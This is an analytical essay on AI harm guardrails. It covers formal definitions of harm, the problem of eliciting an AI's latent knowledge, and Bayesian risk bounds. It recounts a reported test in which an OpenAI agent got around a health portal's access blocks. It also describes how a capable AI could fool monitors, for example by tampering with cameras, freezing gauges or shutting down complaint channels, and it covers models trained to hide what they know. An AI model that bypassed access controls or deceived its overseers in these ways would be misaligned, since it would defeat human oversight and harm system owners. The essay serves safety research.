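The theorem concerns a single agent that takes a single action affecting one person, the user. It makes these assumptions:

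- Each context has a fixed default action, which serves as the baseline for harm.
- No hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome.
- In some context, the user's utility is "outcome dependent" for the default and at least one other action. This means that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of the other, so the choice of action doesn't settle everything.

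Under these assumptions, maximising the user's expected utility is strictly harmful after at least one possible change in how outcomes depend on actions, even if the agent retrains fully after the change.

The proof constructs a changed environment in which the default and another action have equal expected utility. The default causes no harm, because harm is measured against it, while the other action leaves some people worse off and others better off. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the default.

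This is weaker than it sounds in the paper's abstract, which describes algorithms that cannot reason counterfactually as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. An agent that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only when another action ties with the one it chooses, because no action can have higher expected utility. The theorem would not apply to an agent that broke ties in favour of the less harmful action, though the agent would need counterfactual information to do so.

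A second theorem covers any "factual" objective, one that scores only the context, the action and what happens. The theorem requires outcome dependence among the default and two other actions. The proof uses pairs of environments with identical outcome probabilities that differ in which action does more harm. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so its ranking is wrong in at least one. A guardrail whose H describes only what happens will also give the same verdicts in both, so the same reasoning applies to it.

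Richens and colleagues propose to maximise U − λh instead, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. They tried this on a causal model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In this model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. People have to choose λ, because the causal model doesn't determine it.

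### A default level instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility, *d*, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than *d*.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a definition of causation that lets us keep some facts as they actually were while we change the action. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the cannonball still doesn't kill him but we remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him, as most people would expect.

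The default level *d* determines whether Batman harms Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. If Robin had no reason to expect them, *d* is his life without clubs, and he is not below it. If he is Batman's caddy and has received a set every season, *d* is higher, and not giving him the clubs harms him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but perhaps not in European countries where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage and give no general rule for choosing *d*.

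The result also depends on which alternatives the model contains. In one example, Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but he would need 10 seconds to take over. His car steers into a fence, injuring him. Beckers and colleagues assign 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the fence and 0 to the collision. If *d* is 1 and the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob claims he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him.

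Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If the actual outcome is *o* and the action prevented a better outcome *o′*, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and they take the largest value over all the alternatives. For the two treatments, with *d* set at being cured, this gives an expected harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes all 20 deaths in every 100 patients, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 also has 20 deaths, but 16 of those patients would have lived with treatment 2, so giving them treatment 1 harmed them.

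The two groups disagree about which figures are right. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that people can choose standard care as the default when they want to know whether a doctor was negligent. They also offer a counterexample to the definition with a default level. A soldier is drowning. If his officer attempts a rescue, one sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, another will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him, but a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him.

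Both groups have found real faults. The fault in the hospital example is probably the important one for a guardrail, and it is the same as measuring the water agent against a policy of always abstaining. The officer's case matters more for assigning blame afterwards, since blocking his decision would not have saved anyone.

### The choices behind a harm event

Whichever definition the water company prefers, it has to make at least six choices before a model can estimate the probability of H. Each choice depends partly on values, and engineers can work on the rest.

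| Choice | Value judgement | Technical question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What are residents entitled to expect? | What would happen under the baseline? |
| Whose interests count | Do people downstream count, or people not yet born? | Whom does the plan affect? |
| Severity | How bad must a loss of pressure be? | How low will the pressure fall? |
| Time horizon | How much does damage in thirty years matter? | How far ahead are the forecasts reliable? |
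| Consent | Which harms may people agree to? | Did they agree, and did they understand? |
| Small harms to many people | How do they compare with a large harm to one person? | How large is each person's risk? |

The baseline causes the most disagreement. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that the relevant baseline shifts with conversational context, so no act is harmful independently of context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. A guardrail has no conversation to rely on, so someone has to fix the baseline in advance. Filters that limit how much an agent changes the world require the same choice.

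A definition of harm also has to specify whose view of a person's interests to use. Beckers and colleagues usually use the utility function of the person affected, but they allow exceptions. For example, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the better one to use.

*Quantifying Harm* proposes a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single threshold for severity. Outcomes below the range are harms, and outcomes above it are benefits. For the water company, pressure within the normal range would count as neither. This lets a filter ignore minor losses without treating every improvement it forgoes as a harm.

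None of these formulas has a separate variable for consent. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. If the default is everyone's current health, taking his organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But Billy would also end up in worse health if he volunteered to donate a kidney. To avoid blocking that donation, the guardrail's designers must either include his wish to donate in his utility or treat consent as a separate exception.

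Adding up small risks across people can change whether the guardrail blocks a plan. Suppose a plan to sell a new disinfectant would give each of five million customers an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. If H is "this customer dies", its probability is 0.0001% and the plan passes at almost any threshold. If H is "at least one customer dies", its probability is over 99% and the guardrail blocks the plan.

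Intuition is a poor guide to ranking harms. Norcross argues that most people's rankings are circular. They rank one premature death as worse than five million moderate headaches, the headaches as worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, and those risks as worse than the one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that the two comparisons involve different risks. The headaches are compared with the familiar risk of driving to buy headache pills, which people treat as almost zero. The death is compared with the frightening risk of poisonous gas threatening a city, which people exaggerate.

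A total also doesn't show who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty if a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. The designers have to name the groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

### Damage and wrongdoing: the Medicare breach

Some acts are wrong even though they do little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports on an internal OpenAI test in June 2026 in which an agent looked up public spending on medicines. The agent visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way around the portal's blocks on some of its requests. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

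The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", but ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes him as calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, pointed out that the portal was not sensitive, but still called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He also objected to how the government found out. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and reported it on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese also wants to know why the government's own systems missed it.

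On the comparative account, there was little harm here. As far as anyone knows, no patient is worse off, and most of the loss comes from the investigation. If H were "a patient's private data leaks", a guardrail with an accurate model would probably have allowed the agent's plan, since the portal held no such data. The same guardrail would have blocked the plan if H were "the agent enters a system that has refused it access".

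The law makes a similar distinction. Adar and Perry (2023) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that a negligence claim requires proof of actual damage, not just exposure to an unreasonable risk, though they want to change this rule. Australia's cybercrime law, by contrast, prohibits the intrusion itself, and a government task force is examining whether the breach was a crime.

A harm event based on permission requires much less information about what people value. The guardrail needs information about who may grant access and whether they have refused it, and doesn't have to estimate how bad the consequences would be. But such a filter doesn't prevent damage by an agent that has full permission, such as the water agent, which is allowed to operate every valve in the city.

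### How much of a utility function each definition needs

All the formal definitions take values as an input, but they require different amounts of detail about them. The plain comparative account requires only a judgment about which of two outcomes is better for a person. If the definition includes a minimum size of harm, it also requires a measure of how much better that outcome is.

Counterfactual harm needs more inputs, starting with a default action. The formula subtracts utilities, so it also requires a numerical utility for every outcome that might follow the action or the default. If people want to trade harm against benefit, it needs a value for λ as well.

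The yes-or-no version of Beckers and colleagues' definition needs a ranking of outcomes and a default level, *d*. Their measure of how much harm occurred needs numbers only for outcomes below that level, because the formula counts any better outcome as *d*. The water company would have to say how much worse a week without water is than a night without it, but not how residents compare lower bills with a new park. If a plan affects many people, the company also has to compare one resident's loss with another's.

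The utility function that counterfactual harm takes as an input can be very crude, which weakens the case that a guardrail needs the right one. The treatment example uses only two values, 1 for survival and 0 for death. The water company could likewise assign 0 to any outcome in which a given resident dies and 1 to every other outcome, and use its engineers' standard practice as the default action. The resident's expected harm is then the probability that they die but would have survived under standard practice. A guardrail can check for this event, and defining it requires one judgement about outcomes and one about the baseline.

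A two-level scale can't distinguish death from serious injury if the company assigns 0 to both. The filter will then pass a plan that kills someone whom standard practice would only have seriously injured. To block that plan, the company has to add a third level.

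## Whether the world model's answer means what was asked

Even after the water company has settled every question about its harm event, the ELK problem remains. The world model may return the probability that people believe there is an outage instead of the probability that there is one. The two are almost equal on most nights, but they diverge when a plan interferes with the gauges or the complaints line.

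### The SmartVault

The standard example of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices. Its predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would rate highly.

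Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may look as good on camera as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool them all, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Sending in a guard to look has the same weakness, because the system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report.

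The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, so it has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are clumsy, and people label every case correctly. The designers then hope that the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

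- The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

People reach the right conclusion in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. The table shows the same problem at the water company, whose engineers judge outages from pressure gauges.

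| What the plan does | Taps | Gauges | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a routine valve change | On | Normal | No outage | No outage |
| Closes a main by mistake | Dry | Low | Outage | Outage |
| Closes a main and freezes the gauges | Dry | Normal | Outage | No outage |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, and adding cases like it to the training data would make the problem worse. The engineers who write the labels see the same frozen gauges, so they would write "no outage". If 20 of 10,000 labels contain this mistake, the simulator matches all 10,000 and the translator only 9,980, so training favours the simulator. A guardrail that relied on the simulator would pass the plan in the last row.

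Christiano and colleagues try several repairs. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the data truthfully. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of, an observer who checks only a few might miss the one the operator exploits. A reporter that imitates this observer would now make mistakes in training, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred would not. That reporter would still reason with human concepts, so it could miss tampering that no person would think of.

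These are worst-case arguments, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails. They say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce, and they find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. The thought experiment therefore shows only that the data are consistent with either reporter, not that training will produce the simulator.

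The problem has very little to do with human values. Christiano and colleagues focus on straightforward questions that the model has the information to answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room, which is not a moral question. Yet they suggest that reliable answers to such questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI. If they are right, this part of a guardrail could be about as hard as alignment, even though it requires almost no judgements about what matters.

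### What feedback on answers can't settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the thought experiment into a theorem. They separate truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. If Y is the fact in question, an answer *y* is honest when

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

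where P_A stands for the model's own probabilities. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed model is honest exactly when it is truthful. That is encouraging, because it means that developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

The trouble comes with questions that the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. It might learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

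1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce the simulator, provided that the training method has no preference among equally capable models.

The second result holds because "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept" produce the same behaviour in every training case, so a method that uses only behaviour cannot choose between them. A method could choose if it also used information about the model's internal workings, or if it favoured some kinds of model over others. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from feedback alone, but not from other methods. It also assumes that people and the model describe the world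 with the same variables, so it does not address how to translate between different sets of concepts.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward, a lead author of the paper, is also an author of LawZero's 2026 safety case for Scientist AI.

Honesty in this sense is not enough for a guardrail, which has to elicit the model's probability as well as its best guess. Suppose the model's probability of an outage is 2% for one plan and 40% for another. The honest answer is "no outage" for both, but a guardrail with a 3% limit should pass the first plan and block the second.

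### Is the hard part the facts or the definition?

A 2024 exchange on the Alignment Forum, in the discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, was about where the work in a guardrail lies. A sceptic said a guardrail would be fine if its designers could do two things:

1. get access to all the latent variables that matter, from a model that predicts them about as well as the agent does
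2. define harm formally in terms of those variables.

The sceptic thought the first step was the ELK problem and contained all the interesting work. The sceptic also thought the second step might be unnecessary because people could usually judge the latent facts themselves, but admitted that this has some problems. If the model reported that a plan would leave forty homes and a dialysis clinic without water for six hours, the water company's managers wouldn't need a formula to reject it.

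A defender of the framework replied that the difficulty depends on how designers build the world model. If they train an opaque model on raw sensor data and then try to extract facts from it, they probably have to solve ELK, and the defender was not optimistic about that. They could instead train a model to predict the needed variables directly, or have people and language models write a world model by hand, which might be readable from the start.

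The sceptic would call a readable world model a solution to ELK, but doubted that anyone could build one that predicts well enough. For example, it would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, or the guardrail could never let the agent run code. The defender answered that a narrow model can be enough for a narrow purpose. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a chemical is safe to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical has learned much that the model leaves out.

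A model trained to predict the facts directly still needs labels. If those labels come from people who look at gauges, the human simulator fits them as well as before. Independent measurements can help. In a city of 100,000 households, the company could put hidden meters in 500 homes chosen at random. If a plan cut off 1,000 households, there would be a 99% chance that at least one meter recorded it, whatever the control-room gauges showed. The meters would give the model true labels for some cases that would fool an engineer, as long as the agent couldn't find the meters. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a chatbot has manipulated someone.

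The sceptic also doubted that a Bayesian model would solve the problem, because too much of its initial probability might go to hypotheses that imitate people. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only when one predicts it better than the other. The translator and the simulator predict every correct label equally well, so no number of correct labels will change the initial odds between them.

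The starting odds can determine whether the guardrail blocks a plan. Suppose the chance of an outage from the plan that freezes the gauges is 1% under the simulator and 90% under the translator. With 90% of the model's confidence on the simulator and the rest on the translator, the average is 9.9%, and a guardrail with a 3% limit blocks the plan. With 99% on the simulator, the average falls to 1.9% and the plan passes.

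### How Scientist AI separates facts from reports

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to deal with this by changing the training data. Their system classifies every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the data contain only the fact that the society said so.

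The truth of a claim is a latent variable, separate from the fact that someone made the claim. For each question, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help explain the data, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. When the data include a record of someone claiming X, the Explainer must also propose "X is true". Training then adjusts the predictor's estimate of X according to how well X helps explain what people said and what instruments measured. After training, the guardrail queries the predictor for the probability that X is true, because the probability that someone would say X would only be a forecast of human opinion.

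Representing an outage separately from its signs can help. In one example, a water outage has a 5% chance of happening on a given night and three possible signs: a complaint, a pressure drop and a request for a water tanker. Each sign appears on 80% of nights with an outage and 5% of nights without. If the signs are otherwise independent, one of them raises the probability of an outage to 46%, and all three raise it to 99.5%. If the agent's plan shuts down the complaints line, there will be no complaints whether or not there is an outage. In a model that represents the outage separately, the lack of complaints would then leave the probability of an outage unchanged, while a model that represents only complaints would just predict that there will be none.

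But the words "some household loses water" could still come to mean something else inside the model, such as "a well-informed engineer would believe that some household has lost water". Bengio and colleagues expect the data to prevent this, because a single fact can explain all the complaints, measurements, translations and later corrections, while a variable with a distorted meaning would explain some of them and conflict with others. The distorted meaning would also make the model longer to describe, and the training target favours short descriptions.

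This gives Scientist AI the kind of preference among models that Friedl and colleagues' second theorem assumes is missing, but it is less clear that the preference is the right one. A commenter on an Alignment Forum essay, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, pointed out that a strong preference for simple reporters might exclude the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem than the SmartVault because it is supposed to answer questions with the same statements it uses to predict, rather than through a reporter added to a finished predictor.

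The argument also seems stronger for subjects that can be measured directly. An engineer's beliefs can't explain a pressure drop that no engineer noticed, so a measurement of the drop is evidence against the distorted meaning. For a question like "was this user manipulated?", almost all the evidence is somebody's account. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, and say that people can generally only infer their probability.

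They acknowledge that their design does not fully resolve ELK. The model might hold beliefs in internal representations that it can't express as statements, so those beliefs would never reach the Explainer. They are most concerned about a hidden optimiser inside the network that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to make many coordinated errors, which, by their theorem, training is unlikely to produce.

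That reply covers departures from the ideal posterior, but not mistakes in the posterior itself. The theorem measures danger by the probability the posterior assigns to H. If the posterior gave too much weight to the reading "somebody reports an outage", a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still approve the plan that silences the complaints line. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

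They also list two assumptions that developers should test in any real implementation:

- Facts about the world, rather than facts about what people say, play a central part in the explanations that fit the data best. Developers could inspect the Explainer's proposals and compare answers to "X is true" with answers to "someone says X" in many contexts.
- The predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justify it. Developers could check whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, respect contradiction and entailment, and carry over to subjects where the training data consist mostly of reported claims.

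A good human simulator might pass many of these tests, since a careful engineer's beliefs are also consistent under paraphrase and translation. To detect a simulator, testers need cases where they know the truth but a well-informed person would get it wrong. For example, they could remove a surprising measurement from the training data and ask the model about the fact it revealed. The remaining data would have to contain enough evidence to infer the answer.

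### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Some researchers create such cases by training a model to give answers that conflict with what it has learned. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises two of these experiments. Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, they could often find the correct answer in the middle layers regardless of the model's output. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained "secret-keeper" models to use a piece of information, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they had it.

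The quirky models are good news for guardrails because they show that a model can give wrong answers and still contain correct information. But a probe may not find that information on harder questions. A probe trained on labelled examples can also learn to pick out what people believe, for the same reason that a reporter can.

*MechELK* (2026) extends these designs and looks for hidden knowledge in three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses 817 questions on which models tend to repeat common human errors, 1,200 questions for quirky models and 400 scenarios about deception. It measures how often the extracted answer is right and how often the method reports hidden knowledge where there is none. A guardrail's designers would need both figures, since false alarms block good plans.

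*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models instead of models trained specially for the experiment. The researchers try instructions such as telling the model that it is an investigative journalist who reports all facts. A second model checks each answer against a known fact and records whether the answer states the fact, omits it or contradicts it. Vague answers count as omissions, not lies. The difference between omitting and lying matters less for a guardrail that requires a probability, because a model can mislead it by returning a number that is too low.

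*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the training so that the model learns from evaluators of varying quality and is told each time how good the evaluator is. When developers use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model extends the pattern correctly, that answer should be true. But the model could also learn to interpret "ideal evaluator" as a person with more time and better tools who, like the thorough observer from the SmartVault, would still miss whatever people can't understand.

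Researchers can score an answer only if they already know the correct one. The experiments can therefore show that a method fails, but success on known facts is only indirect evidence about facts that nobody can check. Most of the questions concern settled facts, whereas a guardrail depends on predictions about what would follow from an action that nobody has taken yet. Friedl and colleagues would still like to see tests of whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

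### Extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a broader doubt by examining what would follow if a method could reliably perform ontology identification from a limited set of easy examples. An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world, and ontology identification means finding human concepts inside a model that may use different ones.

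It considers questions with yes-or-no answers, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and asks two things of the method. The reporter must be conservative, which means that it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". It must also be helpful, which means that it says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases.
2. Whenever it says "yes" to a new case, it is right, so add that case to the easy set.
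3. Train a new reporter on the larger set, and repeat.
4. If a helpful reporter always exists while any cases remain, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

A small set of simple examples would then be enough to answer the question in every possible situation. The essay argues that this is implausible, because people adjust their concepts to suit their goals when they meet something new. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then had to decide how to classify a very experienced pilot from abroad who had no local licence. The answer depended on what the distinction was for as well as on facts about flying. The small set of examples contained only objective questions, so if the method can extend concepts as people would, the essay asks, "where did the information about our values come from?"

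The water company could face a similar case if the agent shut off the mains and had bottled water delivered to every door. The engineers' past labels don't settle whether those households have lost water, and that depends on why people want a water supply.

Commenters found several weaknesses in the argument. One showed that a reporter could keep improving forever without covering every case. For example, a reporter that classifies essays might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end, but never learn anything about unfamiliar essays. The essay's defenders agreed and suggested requiring each round to solve a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

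Others objected that repetition can't create information that the original examples lack. The essay's defenders replied that the procedure was never proposed as a solution, but was meant to show that the two guarantees lead to something absurd. They acknowledged that they had not found a formal proof of impossibility. The result also depends on a guarantee that there will never be a false "yes". If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be only 37%.

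The most useful reply for a guardrail is that the reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard but clear ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then look for plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe, and nobody would have to decide whether a diamond that has been taken apart and rebuilt is still the same diamond.

The essay's side answered that knowing when to say "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of human values. For example, if an operation turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The reporter seems to need to know what people want from a dog and from a diamond to recognize that mirroring matters only for the dog.

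This is a good objection to a reporter that has to be right about both, but a conservative filter can treat both as ambiguous and block both plans. The training data contain plenty of dogs that have moved or turned around and none that have been mirrored, so a filter could flag mirroring as unprecedented without any information about why it is dangerous. The filter would also block the diamond plan needlessly. Such blocks become a bigger problem as the agent becomes more capable, because a very capable agent will often propose plans without precedent, including some of its best.

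## Acting on several interpretations of harm at once

A filter that blocks ambiguous cases may not need a single correct definition of harm. It could use several weighted definitions and act cautiously on all of them. The water company could then switch on its filter without first deciding whether a morning of brown water counts as harm.

Bengio relies on this idea to do without a formula for harm. He told 80,000 Hours that when a plain-language statement about harm has several interpretations, the predictor gives a probability further from 0 and 1, so the guardrail will probably reject the request.

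But ambiguity moves a probability away from both 0 and 1, and averaging over readings of "harm" can weaken a warning, as it did for the plan that froze the gauges. Suppose a plan is harmless on a narrow reading and certain to cause harm on a broad one, and the guardrail gives the broad reading a weight of 2%. The average probability of harm is then 2%, so the plan passes a 3% limit even if people meant the broad reading. The limit on risk therefore also sets the minimum weight a reading needs to stop a plan by itself.

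The log-odds rule gives improbable readings more influence. If the risk without the plan is 0.1%, a broad reading with a weight of 2% raises the log-odds by about 3.1, enough to block the plan at a threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect a dangerous reading to push the guardrail toward withholding unless the predictor has ruled that reading out.

### One plan, three readings

Suppose the agent proposes to flush the city's mains overnight, which clears out rust but leaves the tap water brown for part of the morning. The designers have told the filter to prevent "harm to residents", and the model finds three plausible readings:

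| Reading of "harm" | Weight | Probability of harm if the agent flushes the mains |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or illness | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| A day without usable water | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Distress or serious inconvenience | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The filter could average over the readings, or go by the worst reading that has enough weight to take seriously. With a 3% limit, the verdict depends on the method:

- The average is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.036, so the filter blocks the plan.
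- If the filter drops readings with less than a tenth of the top weight, the cut-off is 0.07 and the distress reading drops out. The worst remaining probability is 0.02, and the plan passes.
- If it drops only readings with less than a hundredth of the top weight, the cut-off is 0.007 and all three stay. The worst probability is 0.6, and the filter blocks the plan.

The last two filters use the same forecasts, readings and weights. The choice between a tenth and a hundredth determines here whether a minority view of harm can block the plan.

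### How the Bayesian guardrail chooses a cut-off

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues look for a principled way to be cautious by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail also has to consider how plausible each one is.

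In the formal version, each member becomes a theory τ, which assigns probabilities to everything the model might observe. A theory starts with a prior weight P(τ), and the data D change that weight by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Theories that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others. Each theory also gives a probability that H, a yes-or-no variable, equals 1 after a given action in context *x*. Theories can differ about what H means as well as how the world works. The goal is to put an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, τ\*, without knowing which theory is true.

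The simpler of the two main results assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed source. It also assumes that the theories form a list, possibly an infinite one, that the true theory is on it with some prior weight, and that no two theories predict exactly the same data. As data accumulate, the posterior then concentrates on the true theory. The guardrail looks for the theory τ̃ that maximises

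P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

This favours theories that are both plausible and alarming. After enough data,

P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

The proof is that once the true theory has the highest weight, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. For the flushing plan, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so the rule selects the distress reading and gives a 60% risk.

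The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Its proof also relies on the true theory already having the most weight, and by then the guardrail could simply use the most probable theory. The cautious search is most useful before then, when the theorem gives no guarantee.

Assuming independent data is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. If that weight starts at 5%, for example, the chance that it ever drops below 0.5% is at most 10%.

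The guardrail can therefore keep a set of theories large enough to contain the true one. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction κ (the paper calls it α) of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It reports the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the reported figure for any action. The theorem still requires the true theory to have some prior weight, but it allows several theories to predict the same data.

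In the flushing example, the distress reading stays in the set only if κ is at most 0.05. A κ of 0.1 therefore gives a risk of 2% and a κ of 0.01 gives 60%, as the simpler cut-offs did. Suppose the distress reading is right, its prior weight was also 5%, and the company accepts a 10% chance of dropping it from the set. Then κ has to be below 0.005. To choose κ, the company would have to know how small the right reading's prior weight might be, which can't be learned from the theorem.

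The paper also proves a bound that doesn't require this set. The bound equals the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Here that is 0.03/0.005 = 6, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options has ten features that are either 0 or 1. An option's average payoff is the number of places where it and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s both have a 1, and random noise is added to each payoff. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, learns from the payoffs, and tends to choose options that it expects to have high payoffs.

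The bandit explodes if a payoff exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at the average payoff they expected from the best option. Choosing an option with that average makes the bandit explode half the time, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every option.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several risk limits:

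- A guardrail that cheats by using the true list had almost no explosions at low limits, but many at a limit of 10% per step.
- A guardrail that averages over the posterior had no explosions at low limits. At higher limits it had many and generally earned less than the cheating one.
- The rule for dependent data depended heavily on κ. With κ near 0 it rejected almost everything and earned little, even at higher limits. With κ near 1 it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as averaging.
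- The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as conservative as the previous rule with a low κ.

Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires a κ below about 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail rejects almost everything. Intermediate values gave better results but provide no useful guarantee.

The researchers also found that the dependent-data rule overestimated the risk more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, it usually *underestimated* the risk when κ was large. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, which matter less to a guardrail.

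All 1,024 theories use the same definition of an explosion and differ only in the hidden list, so the experiment tests caution about facts, not about the meaning of "harm". To be cautious about meaning too, a guardrail would need a process that generates data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building one to future work.

### Can data settle what "harm" means?

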